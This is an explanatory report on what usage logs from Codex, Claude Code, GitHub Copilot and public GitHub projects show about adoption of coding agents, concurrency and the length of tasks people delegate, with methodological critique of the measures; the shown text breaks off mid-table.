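# How people delegate long tasks to coding agents: what usage logs show about adoption, concurrent agents and task length

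## Coding agents and the records they leave

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software or office task by itself. A person writes a request, and the agent reads files, runs commands and makes edits until it has a result or a question. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent inside Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and OpenAI's Codex, first released in April 2025. They began as tools for programmers, but people now also use them for memos, spreadsheets and data analysis. In early June 2026, OpenAI said Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

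Because the agent works through software, each step leaves a record of what the person asked for, which files the agent opened, how long each command took and how many agents were running at the time. Several companies have published analyses of such logs since the start of 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is the main one for Codex. It compares individual users (people on personal plans), organizational users (people on business and enterprise plans) and OpenAI's workers, who can use the tool without limit.

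### One request, from prompt to stop

A developer might ask an agent to move a company's billing code from an old currency library to a new one and make the tests pass. The agent program sends that request to a language model, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured order to do one thing, such as open a file or run a command. The program carries out the order, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which issues the next tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that this loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of issuing another tool call. The message may be a report that the job is done or a question. The changed code on the developer's machine is often more important than the message.

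*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, gives the timeline of one request to GitHub Copilot. A 9.1-second model call led to a 76-millisecond file read. The timeline also includes builds, requests for the list of errors, a one-second edit, and a failed command that set off a burst of retries. In total, the agent made 36 model calls and 35 tool calls. Most requests are simpler. The average in their data was 6.6 model calls, and about a fifth of requests needed no tools. File reads made up 35% of all tool calls and terminal commands 17%.

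A *turn* runs from the user's request until the agent stops. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn ends when the agent finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn in nearly the same way, as an unbroken run of agent activity between two human inputs. OpenAI calls a series of turns that share one context a *thread*, while Anthropic and Microsoft call it a *session*. A developer who reads the result and asks for a correction starts a second turn in the same thread. If she opens a new window and starts something else, she creates a new thread, and she has two agents working while both threads run.

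Counting every user input in a log overstates how often people step in, because the agent's program also sends reminders, stored instructions and scheduled wake-up messages under the user's label. In the logs behind *TraceDance* (2026), a system that turns real agent sessions into tests, the average Claude Code session had 7.8 inputs labeled as the user's, of which people wrote 5.8. For OpenClaw, another agent, people wrote 3.3 of 10.7.

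An *output token* is a word or part of a word that the model produces, and researchers use the number of tokens as a rough measure of volume. An agent that fails and retries thirty times produces more tokens than one that gets the fix right at once. Datasets also count tokens differently. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, includes the text of the model's hidden reasoning in its output tokens, while Liu and colleagues leave it out.

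A *classifier* is a language model given fixed instructions to label or score logged requests, so that researchers don't have to read them. Johnston and colleagues use one to sort requests by kind of task and another (OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini) to estimate how long a person would need to do each task. Anthropic uses its Claude models in the same way.

### Three clocks

Suppose the billing change would take an experienced developer 6 hours by hand. The agent runs for 40 minutes, 28 in the first turn and 12 in a second turn that corrects a rounding error. The developer spends a total of 15 minutes writing the requests and checking the changes. The same task therefore has three durations, which are easy to confuse.

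The 6 hours are *estimated human time*, which is what Johnston and colleagues mean by the length or complexity of a task. They told the classifier to estimate the hands-on minutes an experienced person would need without AI, excluding waiting, builds and the AI's own running time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, also uses human time for its "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. So a rise in 8-hour requests does not show that any agent ran for 8 hours.

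The 40 minutes are *running time*. Anthropic's turn durations and the Codex study's daily totals also measure running time, and concurrency, the number of agents one person has working at once, depends on it too. In the Codex study, two agents that run at the same time for 40 minutes add 80 minutes to their user's total, so one person's daily total can exceed 24 hours. Running time can be misread as time at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) says in its introduction that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours per week using the tool, but a footnote explains that these are hours in which Claude Code was running.

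The 15 minutes are *attention time*, which logs capture poorly. Jellyfish can separate minutes with some user action from minutes with only agent activity, but reading through a long change without touching the keyboard isn't logged. Liu and colleagues measure the gaps between turns. In Copilot sessions with more than one turn, these gaps made up a median of 80% of clock time. The developer may have spent a gap studying the agent's work or doing something else. Studies of supervision therefore count logged actions, such as approvals and interruptions, or use a classifier to judge who made each decision.

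The *time savings factor* divides estimated human time by attention time, so here it is 360 / 15 = 24. Dividing by the 40-minute running time instead gives 9, which measures the agent's speed rather than the time the developer saved. If she had watched the agent for the full 40 minutes, her attention time would have been at least 40 minutes and the factor at most 9, though the log could look the same.

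### What a log records and what it leaves out

Surveys can record how much people use an agent and whether they think it helps, but the results depend on people's memory and on who answers. Claude Code and Codex both save a file for each session by default. *TraceLab* reports that these files contain the exchange between user and agent, every tool call with its arguments, a timestamp on every event and a token count for every model call. Johnston and colleagues count two of a person's agents as simultaneous if they overlap for at least 30 seconds, which can be checked from the timestamps but which few people could recall at the end of a week.

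The logs mostly don't show what happened to the work after the session. Anthropic says in its June study that it cannot tell whether anyone used the code from a session or threw it away, so it looks for signs within the session, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to the project). A colleague could still reject the billing change days after it passed all its tests.

Usage logs also miss events outside the tool. Anthropic notes in its February study that customers may review an agent's actions later in ways the company cannot observe, and that it cannot tell real financial trades from simulated ones. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* could not determine whether people with several sessions open were splitting up one project or working on separate ones, and could not detect helper agents that a session starts on its own.

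The data also leave out work done in rival tools. Johnston and colleagues report Codex's share of a person's output tokens, but the total counts only tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. A programmer who does half her work in Claude Code therefore appears to use agents less than she does.

Researchers also exclude some activity deliberately. Anthropic limits its June study to interactive sessions, leaving out those started by a script, which it says make up a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues drop non-interactive turns from their running times. These choices make sense for studying how people and agents work together, but they largely leave out the use with the least human involvement, which may well include some of the longest runs.

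### The main datasets

| Study | Owner and tool | Period | Sample | What the researchers could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | OpenAI: Codex, with ChatGPT for comparison | To 11 June 2026, with some series from August 2025 | 3% of users for growth; 4% for kinds of task; 0.1% of individual users who allow training on their data, for estimated human time | Token counts, turn times, use of tools and skills (reusable instructions); classifier labels in place of messages |
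| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Code, and traffic from customers' own software | Late 2025 to early 2026 | All interactive Claude Code use for turn length; 500,000 sessions for questions and interruptions; 998,481 tool calls from customers' software | Whole sessions in Claude Code; isolated tool calls elsewhere |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Code | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people | Classifier labels from transcripts; automatic records such as lines of code changed |
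| Liu and colleagues | Microsoft: GitHub Copilot in two code editors | First week of June 2026 | 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million users, all in the United States | Times, token counts, tool names, success or failure; no prompts, code or answers |
| Jellyfish Research | Jellyfish: Claude Code telemetry | One 30-day window | About 19 million rows of activity data | Which sessions were active when, and commits; no helper agents |

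The samples differ in coverage as well as size. Microsoft's is enormous but covers only one week, and it doesn't include the text of requests, so nobody can use it to estimate how long a task would have taken a person. OpenAI's estimates of human time come from the smallest sample in its study, which excludes business accounts. Johnston and colleagues give the size of that sample only as a percentage, 0.1%. With roughly 5 million weekly users, that suggests a few thousand people in June 2026 and fewer in the months before.

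### Who wrote the Codex study, and how far that matters

All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. According to a note on the paper's first page, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI, and the Duke author, Aaron Chatterji, lists OpenAI first. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) credits the report to OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, which can make it sound like a joint project between a company and three universities. In the same first-page note, the authors thank company reviewers and people who gave editorial feedback, but they mention no outside referee. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the logs contain people's private code and messages and OpenAI has not released them.

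The company has an obvious stake in the answer. The Next Web noted that it may list on the stock market in late 2026 and that AI companies are under intense pressure to show that people are adopting agents. It also noted that the paper has no data on whether the shift to agents improved the quality of work or shortened the total time to finish it. Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude Code. Microsoft sells Copilot, but Liu and colleagues write for the engineers who run the servers and draw conclusions about memory and scheduling, so they have less to gain from impressive usage figures.

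None of this makes the numbers wrong. Counting users, tokens and overlapping turns is simple arithmetic on records a company keeps anyway. Johnston and colleagues publish their counting rules and the full wording of the human-time instructions. They also report unflattering figures, for instance that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

Commercial interest seems more likely to affect the choice of which measure to put first, which start date to use and which percentile to report. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's own post about the study, reports that the number of non-developers among individual users grew 137-fold since August 2025, from what must have been a very small base, but the text of the post omits the figure of under 1%. The classifier results call for more caution than the counts because outsiders cannot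 compare a score with the request behind it. OpenAI describes its human-time thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

Outsiders can check some of these results by comparing competitors' logs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Claude Code and 63 seconds in Copilot, and no shared commercial interest explains why the figures are so close. Anyone can also apply the published instructions for estimating human time to public sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a natural source, since Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with Codex, Claude Code and other agents from more than 700 public code repositories.

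Public logs have their own biases. *AgentLogs* (2026), a rival dataset drawn from agents that run on GitHub's servers, argues that *SWE-chat* is skewed toward successful work because developers had to install a logging tool and commit its records. Nearly all the sessions in *AgentLogs* come from GitHub's own agent. Outsiders can use data like these to test OpenAI's measurement tools, but only OpenAI can compute the share of all Codex users who hand over a day's work.

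## Adoption: how many people use coding agents, and how much

In June 2026, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users but reached fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users, because ChatGPT is so much larger. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), ChatGPT had a billion monthly users that June, and 5 million is about 0.5% of that. Codex's share of volume was much larger, at 16.5% of the output tokens that individual users generated across the two products.

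"Adoption" can therefore mean the number of users, the share of people who use an agent at all, or the share of AI output that comes from it. Johnston and colleagues report both shares for their three groups, as of 11 June 2026:

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
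| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% |

### The number of users

Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than sixfold growth since the desktop app came out in February. *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a starting figure of about 600,000 in early 2026, which would make the growth more than eightfold. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since eightfold growth is also more than fivefold. But Johnston and colleagues give multiples rather than counts, so outsiders can't tell which starting number they used.

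The count then rose even faster, but it also began to cover more than Codex. On 9 July, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, folded the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office tasks. The combined count for Codex and ChatGPT Work passed 6, 7 and 8 million within days, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. On 21 August, OpenAI's head of Codex announced 20 million weekly users. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that he credited them to Codex, but also that internal data obtained by CNBC showed about 20 million for all of OpenAI's coding and work agents. The rise from 5 million to 20 million therefore doesn't show that use of a single product grew fourfold. The August figure probably includes people who ask ChatGPT Work for a slide deck, and ChatGPT Work did not exist in June.

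The August figure appears to be the latest public one for Codex. At a press briefing on 2 December, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers for ChatGPT, but Mediasat's account of the briefing includes no Codex figure. If agent use had stayed at 20 million, it would equal about 1.7% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

### Few users, many tokens

Among organizational users, 17.3% used Codex, which produced 63.3% of the tokens. These shares imply that the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. For individual users, the ratio is at least twenty.

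People who use agents produce more tokens partly because an agent calls the model many times in a single turn, while a chatbot usually answers once. An engineer who moved the same work from ChatGPT to Codex would therefore produce more tokens. Early adopters of agents are also likely to have been heavy users of AI already. Johnston and colleagues mention both reasons but don't separate their effects, which would require following the same people before and after they switched.

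The split between Codex and ChatGPT also only roughly matches the split between agents and chat, because some people just ask Codex questions and some use ChatGPT to search the web. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool.

### Why engineers come out at both 26.8% and 88.3%

Johnston and colleagues report that at organizations outside OpenAI, the average engineer produces 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounts for 88.3% of all the tokens engineers produce. Both figures are for the same people over the same 28 days.

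Suppose a firm has ten engineers. Seven use only chat and produce 1,000 tokens each. The other three use only the agent and produce 20,000 each. The *average share* is the mean of the agent's share of each engineer's tokens. That share is 0% for seven engineers and 100% for three, so the average is 30%. The *pooled share* is the agent's share of everyone's tokens combined, which is 60,000 out of 67,000, or about 90%.

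In symbols, if person *i* produces *t*ᵢ tokens, of which *c*ᵢ come from the agent, then for *n* people:

- average share = (1/*n*) × Σ(*c*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ)
- pooled share = Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*t*ᵢ

The average weights every person equally, while the pooled share weights every token equally. The two measures differ whenever the people who use the agent most also produce the most tokens.

The invented firm is close to the real data. If every engineer used only Codex or only ChatGPT, each Codex user would have to produce about 21 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user to match the published figures. For legal staff, where the average share is 1.9% and the pooled share is 17.6%, the same calculation gives about 11 times. Real users mix the two products, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the gap.

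The pooled share can also rise without anyone new adopting agents. If one of the three agent users starts leaving long jobs running and goes from 20,000 tokens to 200,000, the pooled share rises from 90% to 97%, while the average stays at 30%. The pooled share is therefore a good measure of where OpenAI's computing power goes, but not of how a typical engineer works. The 63.3% for organizations is a pooled share and doesn't mean that most employees work through Codex; far fewer than half do.

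The two calculations differ even inside OpenAI, which puts the average worker's share at more than 85% and the pooled share at 99.8%. So some employees still use ChatGPT for much of their AI work, but they produce few tokens.

The figures by job for firms outside OpenAI come only from firms where OpenAI has good records of job titles. At the median such firm, OpenAI knows the titles of 84.2% of workers, and a small model sorts those titles into job groups. The average for engineers has quintupled since the start of 2026. The share for data and analytics staff has reached 15.2%, and the share is rising at every level of seniority.

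### Developers and everyone else

Since August 2025, the number of non-developers has grown 189-fold among organizational users, 137-fold among individual users and 12-fold inside OpenAI.

Johnston and colleagues report each group's size as a multiple of its size on 1 August 2025. They count people active in the previous 28 days, although OpenAI's summary calls them weekly users. The multiples can't be converted into numbers of people without the starting sizes, which the paper doesn't give. As a rough guess, if one or two million of the individual users in June were non-developers, a 137-fold rise means there were only 7,000 to 15,000 the previous August.

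OpenAI's figure is the smallest because Codex use there had the least room to grow. If nearly all its non-developers use Codex now, a 12-fold rise implies that about 8% of them already did in August 2025, or somewhat more if the company has hired since. From that level, the number of users couldn't have grown 137-fold unless the company had expanded enormously.

Users are classified as developers here by what they ask Codex to do, not by their job titles. A classifier labels each request as software development, other professional work or personal use. Each user then gets the label that appears most often over 30 days, with the most recent request breaking ties. An accountant who mostly asks for scripts therefore counts as a developer. Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. More than 90% of engineers were labelled as developers, and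 more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. This suggests that the labels work in clear cases, but we can't infer much from it about product managers, students or scientists, whose work mixes code and prose.

The starting number may also leave out people who stopped using Codex. According to the note to the growth chart, the labels come from requests made in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If that is the whole procedure, someone who tried Codex on a spreadsheet in August 2025 and gave up by winter has no label and is missing from the August count. The base would then include only people who were still active ten months later, which would inflate every multiple. Developers' growth would be inflated too, so the finding that non-developers grew faster is more reliable than the figure of 137.

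Developers are still the majority, at nearly 60% of individual users and about two-thirds of organizational users, based on adding up the rounded categories in the paper's appendix. General knowledge workers make up roughly 30% of individual users and 26% of organizational users. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had put knowledge workers at about 20% of users, without explaining how it counted them. The two estimates may use different definitions, which is another reason to treat the boundary between developers and knowledge workers as imprecise.

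### New apps, free access and new models

Codex also became much easier to access during this period. At first, people could use it only from a command line, by typing instructions into a text window, which kept out most people who don't program. On their growth chart, Johnston and colleagues mark the later launch of a macOS desktop app together with access for ChatGPT's free plan and low-priced Go plan, followed by a Windows app and an update for knowledge work.

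Some of the growth among individual users must come from OpenAI giving more people access to Codex. A person on the free plan who started using it in the spring may have wanted an agent for months. But OpenAI also released new models alongside the new apps. According to Huxiu, the desktop app and a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were part of the same upgrade campaign, which began in February. In April, OpenAI gave Codex the ability to operate other programs on the user's computer, and GPT-5.5 improved it further. In June, OpenAI added plugins for particular office jobs, a link to ChatGPT's mobile app and free usage allowances.

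July is the hardest month to interpret because the new model, the merged app and ChatGPT Work all appeared on the same day. 董 reports that OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits and kept a five-hour cap suspended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that use of the company's agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price on its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Because the two companies were competing on price and usage limits, a jump in users is weak evidence of how much the agents improved.

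Johnston and colleagues don't estimate how many users each launch brought in. OpenAI could have estimated this by opening Codex to some plans or countries a few weeks before others and comparing them. The timing suggests that wider access and better models together produced the growth, but without such a comparison, the user counts don't show how much each contributed. New users also make smaller and simpler requests, so a surge in sign-ups can lower averages such as turn length.

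### What the gap between OpenAI and other firms can show

Even at OpenAI, the average worker spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025. The average engineer's share passed 50% by December and 90% by March 2026. Among legal and recruiting staff, the share was near zero in January, reached about 20% in early April, and then rose to 75% within a month.

During this period OpenAI ran an internal campaign to bring Codex into all kinds of work, with training sessions and regular feedback. Employees have unlimited use of Codex and also share tips and reusable instructions with one another. The company's figures therefore reflect both a new tool and a deliberate effort to change habits.

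The average OpenAI lawyer or recruiter generates more than 85% of their tokens in Codex, while the figure for the average legal user in an outside firm is 1.9%. Johnston and colleagues attribute this difference between organizations to context, such as access to the right files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results. They argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use should look similar wherever the same model is available.

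The timing of the change in OpenAI's legal department partly supports them. The product improved in April for outside lawyers too, and hardly any of them switched, so a better agent can't have been enough by itself. Something about working at OpenAI must also have mattered.

The cause is much harder to identify, because the study has no comparison that isolates training from the other ways OpenAI's lawyers differ from lawyers elsewhere. They chose to work at an AI company, can ask the people who built the tool for help, and have a professional reason to be seen using it. Their work may also differ from legal work at a bank or a hospital, where confidentiality rules can keep an agent away from the files it needs. An outside firm that copied the training sessions might get a small part of the effect or most of it.

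The token shares may also exaggerate the gap, because they leave out work done with rival tools. OpenAI's staff have little reason to use a competitor's agent, but many outside engineers use Claude Code.

Anthropic is another AI company far ahead of its customers. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, that value has exceeded the company's monthly spending on employees, excluding stock-based pay. The total includes experiments, training data and automated evaluations, so it doesn't measure how many employees have changed their habits. Anthropic also shares most of OpenAI's unusual features, so its example can't settle the question about organizations.

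OpenAI says it believes its own pattern of use "will be the future of work". Outside firms in mid-2026 resemble OpenAI in the second half of 2025, when its engineers were ahead of its other departments in adoption. But the data doesn't show that these firms will follow the same path, and they would have to pay for every token.

### Claude Code, and people who use both

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable user count for Claude Code. Mediasat reports that the company disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without separating consumers from businesses. The 235,000 people in Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions are a sample, so that figure isn't the total number of users.

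Outside estimates of user numbers are limited. Huxiu reports that Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number. If so, Claude Code had at least a few million users at the time, but Huxiu gives no source for the comparison. By summer Codex was growing faster. Huxiu cites estimates from the tracking service TickerTrends that Codex grew 20.8% and Claude Code 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August. TickerTrends has no access to either company's logs, so its figures are better evidence that Claude Code's growth had slowed than of the exact rates. By comparison, Microsoft's one-week sample of Copilot included 3.2 million users in the United States alone.

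Adding up these products' users would count many people twice. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers in February and March 2026. Of those who used coding agents, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used Codex, so some must have used both.

The survey also shows what share of a profession uses agents, which company logs can't show. While 81% of respondents had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The rate was 39% among economists and 4% in education research. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents at more than twice the rate of tenured professors, and people with typically male names at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. The true shares are probably lower, because Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to Claude Max, a paid plan. But the question covered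 only command-line tools, so it missed people who used agents solely through a desktop app.

### Traces on GitHub

Public code can be used to check adoption without relying on any company's count. Coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as a file of instructions for the agent, a line naming it as co-author of a commit, or a branch name typical of agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Each project had at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code.

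By 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects had agent files or a setting that told GitHub to ignore such files. Another 10.1% had no files but had commits with traces of an agent. Together, these give a low estimate of 22.2% for adoption. The high estimate, 28.7%, allows for agents that leave no trace. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits, so the researchers assume that they detect the same share of users among the other projects and scale up the 10.1% accordingly. They call this a very rough approximation.

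*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reran the analysis in April and added nearly 13,000 projects created after the end of August 2025. An earlier run, from October 2025, completes the series:

| Projects | Date of analysis | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing by August 2025 | October 2025 | about 16% | about 23% |
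| Existing by August 2025 | February 2026 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Existing by August 2025 | April 2026 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Created after August 2025 | April 2026 | 71.8% | 76.1% |

The growth in the older projects is more persuasive than the figure for new projects, because it is based on nearly the same set of projects over six months. New projects had at most seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is much easier with an agent, so projects that used one were more likely to be included. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, built by people who could be expected to use agents.

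These studies count a project as an adopter if it shows a single trace of an agent, but adopters vary widely in how much they use agents. Among projects with agent files, 21% of the older ones and 41% of the new ones had an agent's mark on more than a fifth of their commits. Of the older ones, 31.5% had no marked commits. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) looked at 25,264 proposed changes from agents in 2,361 projects and found that intensive use was concentrated in a small subset of projects. Similarly, a minority of users in the Codex logs produces most of the tokens.

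The share of commits is therefore much lower than the share of projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed projects from December 2025 to March 2026 and found that commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% to 6.7% of all activity, excluding ordinary automated bots. Both measures miss much of the agents' work, because developers can switch off the co-author line or commit the work under their own name, and Codex leaves its marks on proposed changes rather than on commits. False positives are rarer. Robbes and colleagues checked about 1,200 traces by hand and found that around 1% were clearly wrong. Actual use is therefore probably higher than these estimates.

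The newest survey of public projects, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, October 2026), checked 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars and found that 26.3% had at least one of the two most common agent instruction files. Among the 89 most popular projects, the share was 59.6%. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table above, because Zarzycki studied far more popular projects and looked only for files. An instruction file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but people can use agents heavily without adding a file.

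Private companies may be further along. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek* reports Jellyfish data in which Claude Code and other tools built on Anthropic's models account for nearly a third of the code changes submitted for review. Jellyfish sells software for analysing engineering teams. Its customers have budgets for new tools and are probably keener on them than most firms. Spending on these agents had grown tenfold since the start of the year, to about 2% of engineering costs.

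## Task length: how many users hand over hours of work

In May 2026, about 25% of the individual Codex users in OpenAI's sample asked the agent for something that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, up from about 2% the previous December. Johnston and colleagues see this as a sign that people hand over larger tasks as the models improve and users learn what to ask for. The rise is probably real, but the way they count it is easy to misread.

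### What the figures count

Johnston and colleagues take each user's longest request of the month, measured in estimated human time, and check whether it passes a threshold *T*:

share over *T* = (users whose longest request that month exceeds *T*) / (all sampled users active that month)

One long request is enough for a user to be counted, so someone who asks for a whole application once and spends the rest of the month correcting typos counts the same as someone who hands over a day's work every morning.

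From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of users who delegated a task longer than one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%, and the share who delegated one longer than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. According to OpenAI, 80.6% delegated a task longer than 30 minutes in May. The one-hour share roughly doubled, a gain of 34.8 percentage points, while the eight-hour share grew about twelvefold, a gain of 23.5 points.

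Among users who had requested more than an hour of work at once, the share who had also requested more than eight hours rose from about 6% in December to 36% in May. The largest group in May, 45% of all users, had a longest request of between one and eight hours, and 30% never requested more than an hour.

The paper's abstract gives the growth in the eight-hour share as "nearly tenfold" since the start of the year, but the text's figures, 2.1% and 25.6%, show slightly more than twelvefold growth. This is probably because the abstract measures from January and the text from December. Johnston and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a January share of about 2.6% would make both statements correct.

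### Who is in the sample

The random 0.1% sample of individual accounts leaves out everyone who doesn't let OpenAI train on their data. People who work with confidential code have a good reason to refuse, so the sample may contain too many students, hobbyists and people with side projects.

The December figure may also depend on very few people. If Codex had about 600,000 weekly users in early 2026, as Huxiu reported, then 0.1% of them is 600 people, and 2.1% of 600 is about 13. The real number could be higher, because more people use Codex in a month than in a week, or lower, because some accounts belong to organizations or have opted out of training. Three people could account for the difference between a tenfold and a twelvefold rise. With 13 people out of 600, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere between about 1.2% and 3.6%, so the eight-hour share would have grown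 between 7-fold and 21-fold, which is still a large rise.

The denominator includes only people who used Codex that month. Fewer than 1% of active individual users used Codex, so probably under 0.3% of all active individual users asked for a day's work in a single request.

Johnston and colleagues publish no such shares for organizational users or for OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a later post about the company's research staff, sorts their tasks by estimated human time, but it reports how often the agent succeeded and how often a person had to step in, not how many researchers passed a threshold.

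Companies may not resemble the individual users. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that developers working on production software for businesses usually handed over only small, well-bounded tasks that took the agent about a minute or less. One participant let the agent run for 20 to 25 minutes, but on prototypes. These figures are how long the agent ran, not how long a person would need for the same work, and the study wasn't designed to measure usage. Still, they suggest that a person building a new app at home may make larger requests than a professional changing a system that customers depend on.

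### Shares of users, and hours of work requested

A reader could easily take 25.6% to mean that a quarter of the tasks people give Codex would fill a working day. The true share of tasks could be far smaller. Suppose each request has a probability *p* of exceeding eight hours and each user sends *n* requests a month. The chance that none of a user's requests exceeds eight hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the share of users with at least one is:

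share = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If every user sends 21 requests a month and 1.4% of requests exceed eight hours, the share of users who send at least one such request in a month is 1 − 0.986²¹, or 25.6%. If every user sends 100 requests, only about 0.3% of requests, or one in 340, need to exceed eight hours to produce the same share.

Most prompts to coding agents probably ask for much less than a day's work. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions from public code projects, 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behavior, 12.6% asked for routine operations in Git, the system that stores versions of code, and only 12.1% asked for new code. A user who spends nearly the whole month on requests like these can still count toward the eight-hour share.

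The thresholds also describe the work people requested, not the time they saved. Axios confused the two when it reported that 70.2% of Codex users had made a request "estimated to save more than an hour of human work". The classifier's estimate doesn't subtract the time the user spent writing the request, waiting and checking the result, or account for whether the result was any good.

If a user would never have done a job by hand, having an agent do it gives them the finished work but doesn't save them the estimated hours, even if the result is perfect. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, respondents said much of their agent use was for work outside their usual tasks, including jobs they would otherwise have put off. Some also found that checking the output took more time than the agent had saved them.

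Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, makes the same distinction in its analysis of 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. It asked three language models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change (one accepted into the project). Although Epoch AI counted only accepted work, it treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

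### Could people simply be sending more requests?

The share of users over a threshold rises when people ask for longer tasks, but also when they send more requests of the same kind. If each request has a 1.4% chance of passing eight hours, a user who sends 5 requests in a month has a 7% chance of doing so at least once, and one who sends 100 has a 76% chance.

The two thresholds together allow a rough test. Assume that all users are alike, that requests are independent of one another and that the mix of short and long requests never changed. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives:

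ln(1 − share) = *n* × ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is constant, the left side grows in proportion to *n*, the number of requests. So the growth in requests needed to explain each rise is:

- over one hour: ln(1 − 0.702) / ln(1 − 0.354) = 1.211 / 0.437 ≈ 2.8
- over eight hours: ln(1 − 0.256) / ln(1 − 0.021) = 0.296 / 0.0212 ≈ 14

Under these assumptions, the requests themselves must have become longer, because growth in the number of requests per user can't explain both the one-hour and eight-hour shares. A 2.8-fold increase would have brought the eight-hour share to only about 6% in May, but a 14-fold increase would have taken nearly every user past one hour.

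February and March are hard to use because, as Johnston and colleagues note, the data for those months is partial. If that means missing days, each user had fewer recorded chances to pass a threshold. By the same formula, May's eight-hour share would have been about 14% instead of 25.6% if only half of that month's requests had been recorded. December and May are better months to compare, though the December figure may be low because many people work less over the holidays.

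Use varies widely from person to person, so the weakest assumption is that all users are alike. At OpenAI in mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* reports that in June, the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers by output per user generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Neither comparison covers people on personal plans, but their use is probably very unequal too.

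It matters how unevenly requests are spread across users, because extra requests from someone who has already passed a threshold don't raise the share of users who have passed it. If a few heavy users send most of the requests, total volume has to grow much more before light users start passing the threshold too. The table shows the same test with invented distributions of requests, where each request still has the same chance of being long and every user's volume grows by the same factor.

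| How requests are spread among users | Growth needed for the one-hour rise | Growth needed for the eight-hour rise |
|---|---|---|
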